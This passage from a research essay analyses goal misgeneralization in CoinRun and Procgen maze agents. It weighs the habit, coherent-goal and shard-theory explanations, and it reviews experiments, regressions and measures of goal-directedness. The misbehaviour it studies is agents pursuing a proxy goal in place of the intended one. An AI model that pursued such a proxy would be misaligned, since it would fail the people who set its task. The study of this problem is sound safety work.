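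- **Features chosen on the shifted levels.** The analysis keeps only the few combinations of channels that matter most to the critic. jbkjr and Langosco used the levels with displaced coins both to choose those combinations and to measure their effect. The coin feature might still have had some effect, and simply been too weak to make the list. Choosing the features on ordinary levels and then measuring them on the new ones would have avoided this.
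- **Two possible causes of a weaker effect.** The early layers might respond less to a displaced coin, or they might respond as before while the later layers give that response less weight. Hilton expected a mixture of both.
- **Extreme examples.** The method illustrates each feature with the images that activate it most. A feature that puts only a small weight on coins can end up with coins in most of its illustrations.

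This doesn't affect the main behavioural finding, but it does make the coin's disappearance from the 2021 attribution maps weak evidence. The later measurement on 950 images is more trustworthy because it directly compares the critic's output with and without a coin and doesn't depend on choosing features.

More recent work suggests that some CoinRun agents barely represent the coin. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained an agent with the same algorithm that Langosco and colleagues used, and let it ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. Asking for help improved its performance, but the methods that relied on the agent's internal state asked only after the agent had made its mistake. When Trinh and colleagues investigated the delay, their results suggested that the internal state does not represent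 the coin at all. That would explain the late requests, since a coin in a strange place would not make the situation look unfamiliar to such a network.

This finding need not conflict with the coin feature reported in 2020, since the two come from different networks. Running right earns the reward whether or not a network detects coins, so training does little to encourage or discourage coin detection.

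### Does the agent see the coin at all?

If the agent only runs right and avoids hazards, as the habit view holds, it will hit some displaced coins by accident, and it should hit just as many when it can't see the coins. Three groups have made some version of this comparison, and their results differ.

Langosco and colleagues computed how often a policy that ignores the coin would collect it by chance. Their agents collected the coin more often than that, even those trained only on levels with the coin at the end. Taken at face value, this means that the coin attracts the agents to some degree, which a pure habit of running right does not explain.

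Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible and ran their own agents on the altered levels. The agents earned nearly as much reward as when the coin was visible, so Shah and colleagues concluded that their agents hit coins only by chance on the way to the end of the level.

Armstrong and colleagues compared their trained agent with a script that ignores the screen and picks at random among moving right, jumping right, and moving down and right. The script collected 55.50% of the displaced coins. The trained agent, tested on 50,000 levels, collected 59.13%. With that many levels, the gap of 3.63 percentage points is far too large to be chance, but they think it plausible that it comes entirely from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava and at not getting stuck, since an agent that survives longer runs into more coins.

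The comparison by Shah and colleagues is the cleanest of the three because it keeps the agent the same and changes only whether the coin is visible. The script used by Armstrong and colleagues differs from the trained agent in both sight and skill, so comparing them can't separate the effects of the two. The baseline in the 2022 study is harder to interpret. Armstrong and colleagues noticed that their own figures looked quite different, and one of the original authors confirmed to them that the two studies had used different baselines. The result may also depend on how the baseline counts levels in which the agent dies, because Langosco and colleagues count a miss only when the agent reaches the end.

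Still, the agents of Shah and colleagues had a different training algorithm and a network with memory, so their behaviour can't show that the original agents ignored the coin. The original agents may still have learned a weak attraction to coins in some situations, alongside their main tendency to run right.

### A few misplaced coins change the outcome

The experiments with varied training levels are another problem for the habit view, at least if the view is that these networks are bound to learn habits. Placing the coin at random in about 2,000 training levels, 2% of the total, prevented most of the failures.

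A tiny difference in reward shifted the result of training from agents that mostly run past coins to agents that mostly collect them. Going by the figures of Armstrong and colleagues, an agent that ignores coins still collects about 59% of the displaced ones and misses the other 41%. If 2% of levels have displaced coins, it loses the reward in about 0.8% of all levels, or an average of 0.08 points out of 10 per level. This estimate is rough and combines figures from two studies.

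Shah and colleagues varied the training levels differently, placing every coin somewhere in the last 20% of the level. Agents trained on these levels went on to collect coins anywhere, including near the start. Their success so far from the training positions suggests that they had learned to respond to the coin itself.

So networks of this kind can learn to go for the coin, even with little variation in the training levels. But in both experiments the researchers trained new agents from the start on the varied levels, so the results don't show that the original agent had a hidden interest in coins. They show which policy training produces under different conditions, and provide little evidence about what is inside a network that never saw a displaced coin in training. If anything, they fit the idea that the original agents ran right because their training gave no advantage to anything more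 complicated.

The commenter adamShimi noticed in the 2021 results that agents also died or got stuck more often as the share of random coins grew. He guessed that a few random coins might be enough to push the network away from simply going right, but not enough to make it competent at the harder task. One would expect this if running right is easier to learn than pursuing the coin.

### Experiments that would decide the matter

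A level whose end lies to the left could separate the two explanations. An agent with a habit of moving right would run away from the end, while an agent trying to reach it would turn left. The character could start in the middle of an otherwise normal level, with the end wall in view on the left and open ground on the right. This would be better than mirroring the levels, because an agent can break down when the whole picture changes, and that failure wouldn't show what it had learned.

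Even so, the test would be conclusive only if the agent turned left, which would refute the simple habit. An agent that ran right might have the habit, or it might be trying to get as far right as it can.

Separating a habit of moving right from the goal of reaching the far side requires a route that goes left before it goes right. For example, the agent could meet a barrier too high to jump, with steps over it that begin a short way back. An agent with the habit would press against the barrier, while one trying to reach the far side would go back to the steps. The barrier and the steps would have to fit on one screen, because a network without memory can't act on something it no longer sees.

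Success here would be strong evidence for a goal, but failure would be weaker evidence for a habit, because the agent might have the goal but lack the skill. Ordinary CoinRun levels give it little practice at retreating. Researchers could add such detours to the training levels, with the coin still at the end, but that would produce a new agent, which might have a goal the original lacked.

Looking inside the original networks would avoid this difficulty. Hilton's team showed one way to do this by editing their network's weights so that it no longer responded to a chosen feature. After they removed the saw feature, the agent lost 12.76% of levels to saws, up from 0.37%, and its other abilities hardly changed. Researchers could remove the wall features in the same way. If the agent still ran right, the sight of the wall did not draw it there.

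A fuller study would trace the preference for rightward moves back from the actor's output. The last layer scores each action by adding a constant to a weighted sum of the network's internal signals. If the preference were purely a habit, it would come from those constants or from signals that are active in every frame. If it came from signals that track where the end of the level is, or where an open route leads, that would support the view that the agent has a goal.

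No published study appears to have done this for CoinRun as of December 2026. *Saliency as causality*, an unfinished draft, comes closest in method. The researchers built a neural simulation of CoinRun and looked for the directions in an agent's internal activity that correspond to saws, boxes and chasms. When they replaced the direction for saws with the one for boxes, which are safe to land on, the agent jumped onto saws much more often. The draft has blanks where the statistics on the size of this effect should be. It also covers only how the agent avoids hazards, which nobody disputes, and not why it runs right.

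*Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares the visual attention of five kinds of CoinRun agent. Its agents trained for 1 million steps on only 10 levels, far fewer than the thousands that agents need to generalize to new levels. They may well have memorized their levels, so their attention maps can't establish what the original agents learned.

Mechanistic work on the Procgen games has focused mostly on the mazes. A comment under *Decision Transformer Interpretability*, a post about a different kind of network, mentions a project that left out CoinRun, though much of its tooling should work there too. *How Does an Agent with Multiple Goals Choose a Target?* analyses a network trained on Heist, the game behind Keys and Chests. That network is a reduced one with five convolutional layers, modelled on the one Hilton's team designed for CoinRun, so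 the same methods could probably be applied to the CoinRun agent's tendency to run right.

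## The view that several goals compete and context decides

The maze network that Mini and colleagues studied steered the mouse to the cheese in some mazes and towards the top right in others. A single fixed goal, whether the corner or the cheese, therefore fails to predict the mouse's behavior in many mazes. Mini and colleagues propose that the policy has several goals and that features of the maze determine which one it pursues.

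### Shard theory

Alexander Turner, who supervised the study, had already developed a theory of this kind with Quintin Pope, originally about people. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, the Berkeley research centre where Turner was a postdoc, describes human values as influences on decisions, each activated by particular contexts. In its example, a person sees a friend smile, and the brain's reward centre responds. Learning then strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to tell a joke. Over time this builds an influence that favours friendship in similar situations. Pope and Turner call such an influence a shard.

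The same account applies to artificial networks. Udell and Noosphere89, in a forum guide to the theory, define shards as "contextually activated, behavior-steering computations in neural networks". When a shard leads to reward, training strengthens the circuits behind it, and similar inputs become more likely to trigger it. Nothing in this process pushes the agent towards a single goal, and any cue that regularly came before reward can produce its own shard.

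The mouse earned its reward by crossing the maze to the top right and then reaching cheese close by. Shard theory therefore predicts a pull towards the top right and a separate pull towards cheese. The pull towards cheese should be strongest in mazes that resemble those where the mouse was rewarded, with the cheese near both the mouse and the corner.

### Forecasts made before the results came out

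In *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*, Turner, posting as TurnTrout, invited readers to forecast the findings. The team had finished its first phase of experiments but had not released anything, and its members had recorded their own predictions as they worked.

In answer to one question, readers divided their confidence between three possibilities: the network plans towards a single objective, it has several contextually activated goals, or it has something weirder. Their answers varied widely. One reader gave these 10%, 60% and 30%, another 10%, 20% and 70%, and a third 80%, 15% and 5%. A fourth put 0.5% on a single objective and 99% on something weirder, and said that the figure for several goals depended on the definition.

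Readers agreed more about what the team would conclude. Most gave a probability between 60% and 85% that the team would report at least two sub-policies, one for the cheese and one for the corner. The reader who had objected to the definition wrote "conclude what you want" instead of giving a number.

Mini and colleagues say that shard theory led them to predict that straight-line distance to the cheese would matter even after they controlled for path length. Testing this was the one behavioural experiment that Turner proposed before the project began, so they did not invent the explanation after seeing the data. But some readers expected the result too. One gave it a 70% probability. Another, who had talked to the team and warned that his answers might be spoiled, argued that this type of network would find it easiest to learn "go to the cheese when nearby". That argument is based on the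 network's architecture and doesn't require shards, so the result is only weak evidence for shard theory over its rivals.

### Ten thousand mazes

For the main behavioural study, Mini and colleagues picked 10,000 maze seeds at random, each of which produces a different maze, and recorded one run in each. They then discarded two kinds of maze:

- **Mazes without a decision square.** Only one route joins any two squares, so the path to the cheese and the path to the corner start out together and usually part at some point. If the cheese lies on the way to the corner they never part, and the mouse has no choice to make.
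- **Mazes with the cheese in the top-right five-by-five block.** The network had trained on cheese in those positions, and the cheese would probably have been only a few steps from the decision square anyway.

This left 5,239 runs in mazes that forced a choice. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, or about 3,740, even though this network is known for ignoring the cheese.

The mouse missed the cheese in the other 1,500 or so runs, but it probably did not go to the corner in all of them, because in some mazes it reaches neither target. Mini and colleagues show one maze in which it sets off towards the top right but stops short of the corner, and another in which it settles towards the bottom right. In their forum post, they say they first dismissed such runs as exceptions because they expected to find a cheese goal and a corner goal. They came to think that the agent's goals are "richer"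 than those two.

What Mini and colleagues call the corner goal may be a vague pull towards one part of the maze, close to the location bias of the habit view. During training there was always cheese somewhere in the top-right block, and the run ended when the mouse touched it, so the network never had to learn where in the block to go if there was no cheese there. If this simpler explanation is right, the cheese goal competes with a bias rather than with a second goal.

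### Predicting the choice from three distances

If context decides, features of the maze should predict the outcome. Mini and colleagues tested this with logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results to a constant to get a score z, and turns the score into a probability:

P(mouse reaches the cheese) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A negative weight on a distance means the mouse is less likely to reach the cheese when that distance is longer. The version they used also penalizes large weights, which tends to set the weights of unhelpful features to exactly zero. They fitted the weights on 80% of the mazes, checked the predictions on the remaining 20%, and repeated this with ten different splits.

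The analysis started with 11 features. Ten were distances between pairs of landmarks, measured either in a straight line or in steps along the path, and one measured the cheese's position on the grid. Always guessing "reaches the cheese" is right 71.4% of the time. Only six features beat that baseline on their own, and all six were distances from the cheese to something else. The distance from the decision square to the corner did not beat it by either measure.

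Many of these distances rise and fall together, which can make their weights unstable and even reverse their signs. Mini and colleagues therefore fitted the six useful features together on 2,000 random splits and kept the three whose weights never changed sign. With only those three, the regression was correct on 82.4% of held-out mazes.

| Distance | Weight | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese to top-right square, straight line | −1.405 | 75.9% |
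| Decision square to cheese, in steps | −0.577 | 81.9% |
| Decision square to cheese, straight line | −0.516 | 81.7% |

The constant is 1.355. Predictions based on the three distances are wrong 17.6% of the time, compared with 28.6% for always guessing cheese. Some of the remaining errors are unavoidable because the policy samples its moves from a probability distribution and each maze was run only once.

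Mini and colleagues don't state the units of the distances, but the units can't be maze squares. At −1.405 per square, cheese ten squares from the corner would have a score below −12, and the mouse would almost never get it. The weights make sense if each distance is standardized, so that 0 is the average across mazes and 1 is one standard deviation above it. Under rough assumptions about how the distances vary, the weights then imply that the mouse gets the cheese in about 71% of all mazes, which matches the observed rate.

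On that reading, a maze in which all three distances are average has a score of 1.355, so the probability of reaching the cheese is

1 / (1 + e^(−1.355)) ≈ 0.79

If the cheese is one standard deviation further from the corner and nothing else changes, the score falls to 1.355 − 1.405 = −0.05 and the probability to 49%. If the cheese is at the average distance from the corner but one standard deviation further from the decision square on both measures, the probability is 57%. These figures are only illustrative, because Mini and colleagues warn that the sizes of the weights are unreliable and base their argument on the signs.

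All three signs are negative, as shard theory predicts. The distance from the cheese to the corner matters most. In one maze that Mini and colleagues show, the mouse detours four squares to pick up cheese near the corner. In another, it won't go two squares out of its way for cheese further from the corner.

Maze size, which was not among the 11 features, may account for part of this effect. The training and test mazes range from 3 by 3 to 25 by 25 squares, and only a large maze can have cheese far from the corner. A team member who plotted the mouse's success against the position of the cheese pointed out that the far positions all came from large mazes and that the plot was not direct evidence of causation.

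### Does straight-line distance really matter?

The weight on straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese is the most interesting of the three, because an agent that was simply good at getting cheese would ignore that distance. With the discount factor used in training, cheese n steps away is worth 10 × 0.999ⁿ, which is 9.90 at 10 steps and 9.61 at 40. Cheese just behind a wall is still worth 9.61 if the way round takes 40 steps.

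Straight-line distance would also make no difference to an agent with two goals that assigns fixed values to the cheese and the corner, discounts each by the number of steps, and picks the better one. If it affects the mouse's choice, the mouse does not choose this way. Mini and colleagues conclude that visual closeness to the cheese activates the pursuit of it, even though the network sees the whole maze at once.

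The trouble is that cheese that is close in a straight line is usually also close along the path. The two distances have a correlation of 0.886, which makes it hard for a regression to divide the credit between them. A correlation that high multiplies the variance of each weight by

1 / (1 − 0.886²) ≈ 4.7

and Mini and colleagues treat anything above 4 as a warning sign.

Removing features from the regression doesn't settle the matter. Without the straight-line distance to the cheese, accuracy falls from 82.4% to 81.7%, a difference of about seven mazes in a test set of roughly a thousand. Without the path distance, it falls to 81.9%. Removing both leaves only the distance from the cheese to the corner, and accuracy falls to 77.3%. The distance from the decision square to the cheese clearly matters, but either measure of it can replace the other with hardly any loss of accuracy.

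The evidence for path distance is better. Mini and colleagues compared mazes in which the path to the cheese was short or long while the straight-line distances stayed the same. The mouse was far less likely to go for the cheese when the path was longer. The questionnaire had raised the worry that a long path might only give a randomly moving mouse more chances to go wrong. The comparison answers this worry because it uses the probabilities of the mouse's moves, not whether it eventually arrived. The paper has no matching comparison for straight-line distance.

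Attempts to repeat the straight-line result have gone less well. Mini and colleagues write that their conclusions held on a second set of 10,000 mazes. But in a comment under their forum post, a member of the team reports that straight-line distance to the cheese did not help in certain regressions on that set, and was not sure why.

Mini and colleagues also fitted the three distances to 13 networks trained with cheese in top-right regions of different sizes, including the one they mainly studied. Path distance and the distance from the cheese to the corner had negative weights in all 13. Straight-line distance to the cheese had a negative weight in nine, zero in three and a positive weight in one. This is weak evidence against the effect, since each fit used only about 550 mazes and the penalty on large weights often sets one of two correlated features to zero. (In the regression with six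 features, the paper prints a positive weight for this distance although the text says that its sign never changed, so there is probably a minus sign missing.)

Mini and colleagues are more careful in the appendix to their paper than in the main text, and the appendix seems about right. In it, they say they are confident about path distance and "more cautious" about straight-line distance, though they suspect that both affect the mouse's decisions.

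Even a reliable effect of straight-line distance to the cheese would not show that the network has goals. The network consists mostly of convolutional layers, which pass information only between neighbouring parts of the image, so distant cheese may have less influence on what the network computes around the mouse. Supporters of shard theory would say that distance weakens the cheese shard, and supporters of the habit view would say that the cue is fainter, but both would expect the mouse to behave the same way.

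### The network had practice at finding cheese

The biggest limit on this evidence is that Mini and colleagues mainly studied a different network from the standard example of goal misgeneralization in a maze. Langosco and colleagues trained 15 maze networks, placing the cheese at random within a square block in the top-right corner. The block was one square wide for the first network, two for the second, and so on up to 15. The standard example is the first network, whose cheese was always on the same square. Mini and colleagues mainly studied the fifth, whose cheese could be anywhere in a five-by-five block.

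Those two networks had different things to learn. If the cheese is always on one square, a mouse that goes to that square collects every reward, and the network can ignore the cheese. If the cheese can be anywhere in a five-by-five block, the mouse earns nothing until it finds the cheese, so training rewarded the network for crossing the maze to the top right and then going to the cheese. In the smallest mazes the block covers the whole maze, so this network had also trained with cheese right next to the mouse's starting square.

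On this view, it is not very surprising that the network sometimes goes for cheese elsewhere, though it is surprising how far this behaviour spreads. Similarly, CoinRun agents trained with the coin somewhere in the last fifth of the level went on to collect coins anywhere.

The networks trained on the two smallest blocks, however, did not pursue cheese outside the top-right five-by-five area, so Mini and colleagues left them out of the regressions. One of them is the fixed-corner network of the standard example, so the behavioural evidence for several goals doesn't extend to the original case. It is still an open question whether that agent had the corner as a goal or only a tendency to move towards it. A defender of shard theory, commenting on Mini and colleagues' forum post, agrees that the fixed-corner policy "just learned to go to that square".

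### Mixtures that nobody can explain

*Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning* (Dorn, Alex and Krueger, 2023) starts from agents that receive their goal as part of their input, a setup known as goal conditioning. In the paper's simple environment, the designer could specify some goals this way but not others. The agents generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, and the choice between them was "often inexplicable".

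Dorn and colleagues suggest that subtle features of the environment act as unintended instructions, which they call implicit goal conditioning. In the maze study, the position of the cheese would be one such feature. But this explanation is useful only to the extent that researchers can identify which features matter. Otherwise, an agent whose goals depend on context looks the same as one that chooses at random.

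Average scores can hide this kind of mixture. In an appendix, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* tests whether its agents failed because they pursued the proxy or because they had become incompetent. It scores the agents on the proxy in levels where the proxy diverged from the true goal, and the trends in those scores mirrored those in true reward. This is good evidence that the agents kept their skills. But an agent that pursues the proxy in some levels and the true goal in others could produce the same averages as one in which the two goals compete in every level. Distinguishing these cases requires a level-by-level analysis like that of Mini and colleagues.

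### Does "several goals" explain anything?

Researchers can add a goal after each surprising behaviour as easily as they can revise a single one, so the view that an agent has several goals explains something only if it rules out some behaviour.

The regression does rule some things out, because its predictions for new mazes could have failed and mostly did not. But it predicts behaviour from three distances and has no variable that represents a goal. Mini and colleagues correctly argue that if features of the maze predict the outcome, the network is not choosing its goal at random, but a collection of habits would be just as predictable. The rule "head for the top right, but turn towards cheese that is close" covers most of what the regression found, and it could equally describe two goals or two reflexes.

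The mouse's skill at navigating the maze is better evidence for goals. A reflex that only pointed it at the cheese would leave it stuck in dead ends, but this mouse can follow a winding path to cheese in places where it never found any in training. Mini and colleagues also found channels inside the network that track the cheese, and could steer the mouse by editing those channels.

Unlike the regression, shard theory uses the agent's training history to predict which contexts should matter. It correctly predicted that the mouse would favour cheese near the corner. Mini and colleagues also expected the mouse to seek cheese less when the decision square was far from the corner, since such a situation is less like training, but their first regression, which had four features, gave the opposite sign. They suspected a statistical artefact, and the later analysis supported them, as this distance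 predicted nothing on its own.

However, the opposite sign is what we would expect if two goals compete and a distant corner has less influence. Either sign would have fit some version of the view that several goals compete, so this feature could not have been evidence against that view.

A fairer test would be to train a new network with the cheese always in a bottom-right block. Shard theory would predict that this network seeks cheese most when the cheese is near the bottom-right corner. Researchers can't run this test on the 15 existing networks, because those all trained with the cheese in the top right.

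## What would separate a goal from a heuristic

Psychologists had much the same argument about rats in the 1940s. A rat that always starts in the same place and finds food in the same place may have learned where the food is, or it may have learned to turn right. Edward Tolman thought animals learn the layout of their surroundings and use that knowledge to reach what they want. Clark Hull thought they learn responses to stimuli, and he recommended thinking of an animal as a self-maintaining robot.

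*Place vs. Response Learning* (Goodman, 2021) describes how researchers used a plus-shaped maze to separate the two explanations. In one design, the rat always starts in the north arm and turns right to find food in the west arm. During these trials, a rat that has learned a response (turning right) behaves the same as one that has learned a place (the west arm). The experimenters then start the rat in the south arm. A rat that has learned the response turns right again and ends up in the east arm, where it has never found food, while a rat that has learned the place turns left.

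Neither side won the argument. Most rats went to the place after a little training but made the old turn after a lot of it. They were also more likely to go to the place when there were landmarks around the maze, and to repeat the turn when the surroundings were bare. The psychologist Frank Restle concluded that nothing in a rat's nature makes it one kind of learner or the other, and that further attempts to prove otherwise would be fruitless. The argument about the Procgen agents may well end similarly, with different answers for different games and training levels. But changing the starting arm did show what a particular rat had learned, and a few similar tests could show what a particular network has learned.

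### Five marks of a goal

*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes goals as representations that steer behaviour towards whatever makes the goal more likely to be achieved, and that combine with knowledge about the world. For example, a runner who wants to avoid injury starts to stretch after learning that stretching helps. A habit need not adjust in this way. Abel and Ho don't offer these two properties as a strict definition, but they explain why the following observations would count as evidence of a goal.

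One sign of a goal is that an agent reaches the same end from new starting points and round new obstacles. *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* (Samengo, 2017) treats this as characteristic of goal-directed agents. The rat experiments complicate this. In the first version of the design described above, the only landmark was a reflective disc, and the experimenters moved the disc instead of the rat. Goodman points out that a rat that followed the disc might only have learned to run towards a disc, which is a response to a stimulus. A mouse that goes to visible cheese in a new place could be doing the same.

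A detour is harder to explain as a heuristic if the agent gives something up to make it, especially if it first has to move away from its target. An agent has no reason to make that sacrifice for an outcome it doesn't value. The Keys and Chests agent appears to pass this test, since it went out of its way for keys it could not use.

An agent's behaviour on arrival also helps separate a goal from a heuristic. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow argued in 1943 that all purposeful behaviour may be said to require negative feedback, in which signals from the goal restrain movements that would overshoot it. An agent with a destination should therefore stop there or come back, unless it can't overshoot its goal. The CoinRun agent neither stopped at the permeable wall nor came back to it.

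A fourth mark of a goal is consistent trade-offs. If an agent will walk ten extra steps for cheese in one maze, it should do so in another maze where the detour and the alternatives are the same. Abel and Ho give the example of a rat that knows how to collect a big cheese and a blue one on its left, and also how to collect the big cheese and a pink one on its right. If the rat averages the two behaviours, it walks straight to the big cheese and misses both small ones, but if it combines the two goals, it plans a route past all three. A network that blends two pulls move by move could also end up at neither target, as the maze mouse sometimes does.

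The last sign of a goal is an internal target, meaning a signal inside the network that corresponds to the destination and causes the behaviour. Correspondence alone is not enough, since the coin detector in the 2020 CoinRun network tracked coins but the agent ran past them.

The three views predict different results:

| Mark | Coherent wrong goal | Habit or location bias | Context-triggered goals |
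|---|---|---|---|
| Same end from new starts and round new obstacles | Yes, as far as the agent's skill allows | Only where the usual moves happen to lead there | Yes, but the end varies with the situation |
| Costly detours | Yes, even away from the target at first | No | Yes, for whichever target is active |
| Stopping or returning | Stops at the end or comes back to it | Carries on in the usual direction | Stops, or turns to another target |
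| Consistent trade-offs | One ranking of outcomes fits every level | No ranking, only reactions to cues | A ranking that shifts with the cues |
| Internal target | One signal, and changing it moves the destination | Signals for cues and directions, none for a destination | Several signals that compete |

The table does not include the standard test for animals, in which experimenters make a reward worthless and see whether the animal still works for it. *Investigating habits*, a review of this research, describes an early version in which animals learned to press a lever for a reward. The experimenters then paired the reward with a drug that causes nausea and put the animals back at the lever, this time with no reward available. Animals without much extra training pressed less than before. They must have been acting on an expectation of the reward, because if they had merely been responding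 to the lever, they would have pressed as much as before.

The Procgen networks can't take this test. They stopped learning when training ended and they don't observe reward, so an experimenter can't tell the mouse that cheese is now worthless. Keys and Chests comes closest, because surplus keys have no value and the frame shows how few chests there are. The agent collected them anyway, as if by habit. However, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, warn that goal-directed actions can look like habits if the loss of value is not thorough enough. That may apply here, because keys were always scarce in the training levels and the agent had little chance to learn that a key could be worthless.

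### A grid with one dead end

A small example shows how much the environment matters. An agent starts in the bottom-left square of a five-by-five grid and can move up, down, left or right. Suppose it follows a shallow heuristic of going up if the square above is free and right otherwise. On an empty grid it goes up four squares and then right four, reaching the top-right corner in eight moves, the fewest possible.

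Suppose a second agent finds a shortest path to the top-right corner and goes up first when several are equally short. On the empty grid, it makes the same moves as the heuristic from every starting square, so an observer can't tell the two agents apart, no matter how many runs they watch.

Two squares of wall are enough to separate them. In this diagram S is the start, G is the corner and # is wall:

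```
. . . . G
# . . . .
. # . . .
. . . . .
S . . . .
```

The agent that follows the heuristic moves up two squares and gets stuck, with walls above it and to its right. The path-finding agent turns right before the dead end and still arrives in eight moves. If it starts inside the dead end, it first steps down, away from the corner, and then moves two squares right, three up and two right.

Patching the heuristic doesn't help much. If we add "otherwise go down", the agent steps down, finds the square above it free, and goes back up, over and over. If the agent prefers right to up, it gets through this grid, but a mirror-image dead end along the bottom row would trap it. The agent needs to see the dead end before entering it, or remember it afterwards.

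CoinRun is more like the empty grid, since its levels seldom require the agent to turn back. The success of the script that only moved right suggests that an agent can do well there by always heading in one direction.

The Procgen mazes are full of dead ends. Two junctions can have the same open squares around them even though the way to the corner is up from one and left from the other, so a rule based only on the neighbouring squares can't be right at both. If such a rule were right half the time, it would get past ten junctions in about one maze in a thousand (1/2¹⁰). A directional heuristic alone can't explain an agent that reliably crosses these mazes.

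One cleverer heuristic is to keep one hand on the wall. In a maze without loops, a walker who does this will eventually pass through every corridor, and so will reach the corner without aiming for it. But this rule requires remembering which way the walker was last heading, and the maze networks have no memory. It also leads into dead ends, while a good path-finder goes straight to its target.

So the maze agent very probably computes something about routes from the layout of the whole maze. A route needs an end point, but the network doesn't need a sophisticated way to select one. One simple way to solve a maze is to block off every dead-end square except the start and the end, and repeat until only the route is left. Layers that pass information between neighbouring squares could do something similar, with weights that always keep the top-right corner from being blocked. Nobody has shown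 that the maze network works like this. If it does, it really finds paths, but their end point is as fixed as the direction "right" may be in CoinRun.

The network that Mini and colleagues studied might combine the same skill with a slightly less crude choice of destination, such as "the top right, unless there is cheese nearby". An agent like that would reach its target from new starting points and take long detours to get there, but a small change in the position of the cheese could send it somewhere else. The maze results can therefore look like a goal to one researcher and a bias to another. An agent that chooses its destination crudely could still be dangerous, because it can still get round obstacles on the way.

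### Useful description or fact about mechanism

Researchers also disagree about what the marks are evidence of. On Dennett's descriptive account, a goal only has to be useful for predicting the agent's behaviour. On the mechanistic account, a goal is something inside the agent that causes its behaviour, and the first four marks are signs of it.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned the descriptive account into a number, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It expresses how much better an observer can predict an agent's actions by assuming that it pursues a certain utility function U, a score for outcomes, than by assuming that it acts at random. For a policy π,

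MEG(π, U) = max E[ Σ ( log π′(d | s) − log(1/n) ) ]

The sum runs over the agent's decisions, d is the action it takes in situation s, and n is the number of actions available. E is the average over the agent's actual behavior. The maximum is over a family of model policies π′, each as random as possible given the average utility it achieves. The family covers every level of competence, so a clumsy agent can still count as somewhat goal-directed.

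In their example, a mouse stands between two squares, one of which holds cheese, and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. Cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1. The model policy that predicts this mouse best also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, so the average logarithm of its predictions is

0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50

A random guess scores ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69, and the MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would have a MEG of 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

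A mouse that always went away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because the measure counts avoiding an outcome as just as goal-directed as seeking it. An easy fix is to give the score a minus sign when the agent does worse than chance. Other limits are more serious for the Procgen agents.

MEG compares a goal with random behaviour, while the agent-or-device test compares it with a list of rules. A skilful heuristic is far from random, so it can score as high on MEG as a goal. On the empty grid, the heuristic and the path-finding agent make identical moves, so they get identical scores.

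The result also depends on which variables the utility function can refer to. If the function can refer to the agent's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because it perfectly pursues the goal of acting as it does. "Always press right" would then count as a goal. If the researchers leave out the variable the agent cares about, the score may be misleadingly low. MacDermott and colleagues therefore describe MEG as a measure of the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides.

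MEG also cannot distinguish a true goal from a spurious one that predicts behaviour in the situations tested. MacDermott and colleagues cite the original goal misgeneralization study on this point. In the CoinRun training levels, "get the coin" and "reach the end" would get about the same MEG score.

They also computed optimal policies for a small grid with a cliff, and made the goal easier to reach by enlarging it from one square to a longer strip. As the goal became easier, its MEG fell, because more policies would have reached it anyway. The right-hand end of a CoinRun level is an easy goal in this sense, so getting there is weak evidence that the agent was trying to reach it.

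Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that any measure of this kind shows only how well a formal model fits a system, not an objective property of the system. Some of their examples are puzzles about definitions, which they accept have technical solutions. For instance, if a maze has no cheese, every strategy is equally good for getting cheese, so wandering looks the same as a determined search.

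Their objection about granularity is much harder to answer. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, any food or an end to its hunger, and it would take the same path in each case. An experimenter can design a maze to separate any two of these goals, but there will always be finer distinctions left to test. Similarly, the CoinRun agent's goal could be described as reaching the end wall, reaching the end of the level or going as far right as possible.

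Rajcic and Søgaard are just as doubtful about looking for goals inside a system. Different systems, or different parts of the same system, may produce the same goal-directed behaviour by different mechanisms, so there may be no common pattern to find. A goal may also lie partly outside the agent. For example, a mouse that hunts for cheese may register only that it is looking for something yellow. To support their argument, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, then trained a classifier to identify each network's task from its weights. The classifier did no better than chance.

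This experiment is weak evidence about agents because the networks sorted data points instead of acting in an environment, and the classifier used only their raw weights. Many different sets of weights can produce the same behavior, so weights are a poor place to look for a common sign. The activity of a running network is more promising, and Mini and colleagues found signals there that track the cheese.

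The rat experiments support the other side. Two rats can behave identically throughout training and still have learned different things, and it takes an unusual test to reveal the difference. Goodman reviews evidence that place learning depends mainly on the hippocampus and response learning on the dorsolateral striatum, so the behavioural distinction corresponded to a real difference in mechanism. That doesn't prove that every goal has a location in the network. Rajcic and Søgaard cite research on mice whose brains tracked their progress through a task instead of the goal itself, so a researcher who finds no target signal should be slow to conclude that there is no goal.

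Some definitions lie between the two accounts. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system whose policy would change if its actions had different effects. This definition is causal and does not require any particular internal representation. If someone swapped the effects of the left and right actions in CoinRun, the trained network would run left indefinitely, because no single frame would reveal the swap and the network has no memory. The training process would adapt by producing a different network. The maze network can take another route when a new wall blocks a corridor, but it adapts only to changes visible in the frame.

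For the first four marks, the disagreement matters less in practice than it seems to. Rajcic and Søgaard recommend watching how an agent behaves in simulations under varying constraints and looking for persistence, among other things. A supporter of the mechanistic account would run the same experiments. The two sides differ most over the fifth mark, and over whether an internal signal could be grounds for rejecting a description that fits everything the agent has done so far.

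### Testing behaviour and internals together

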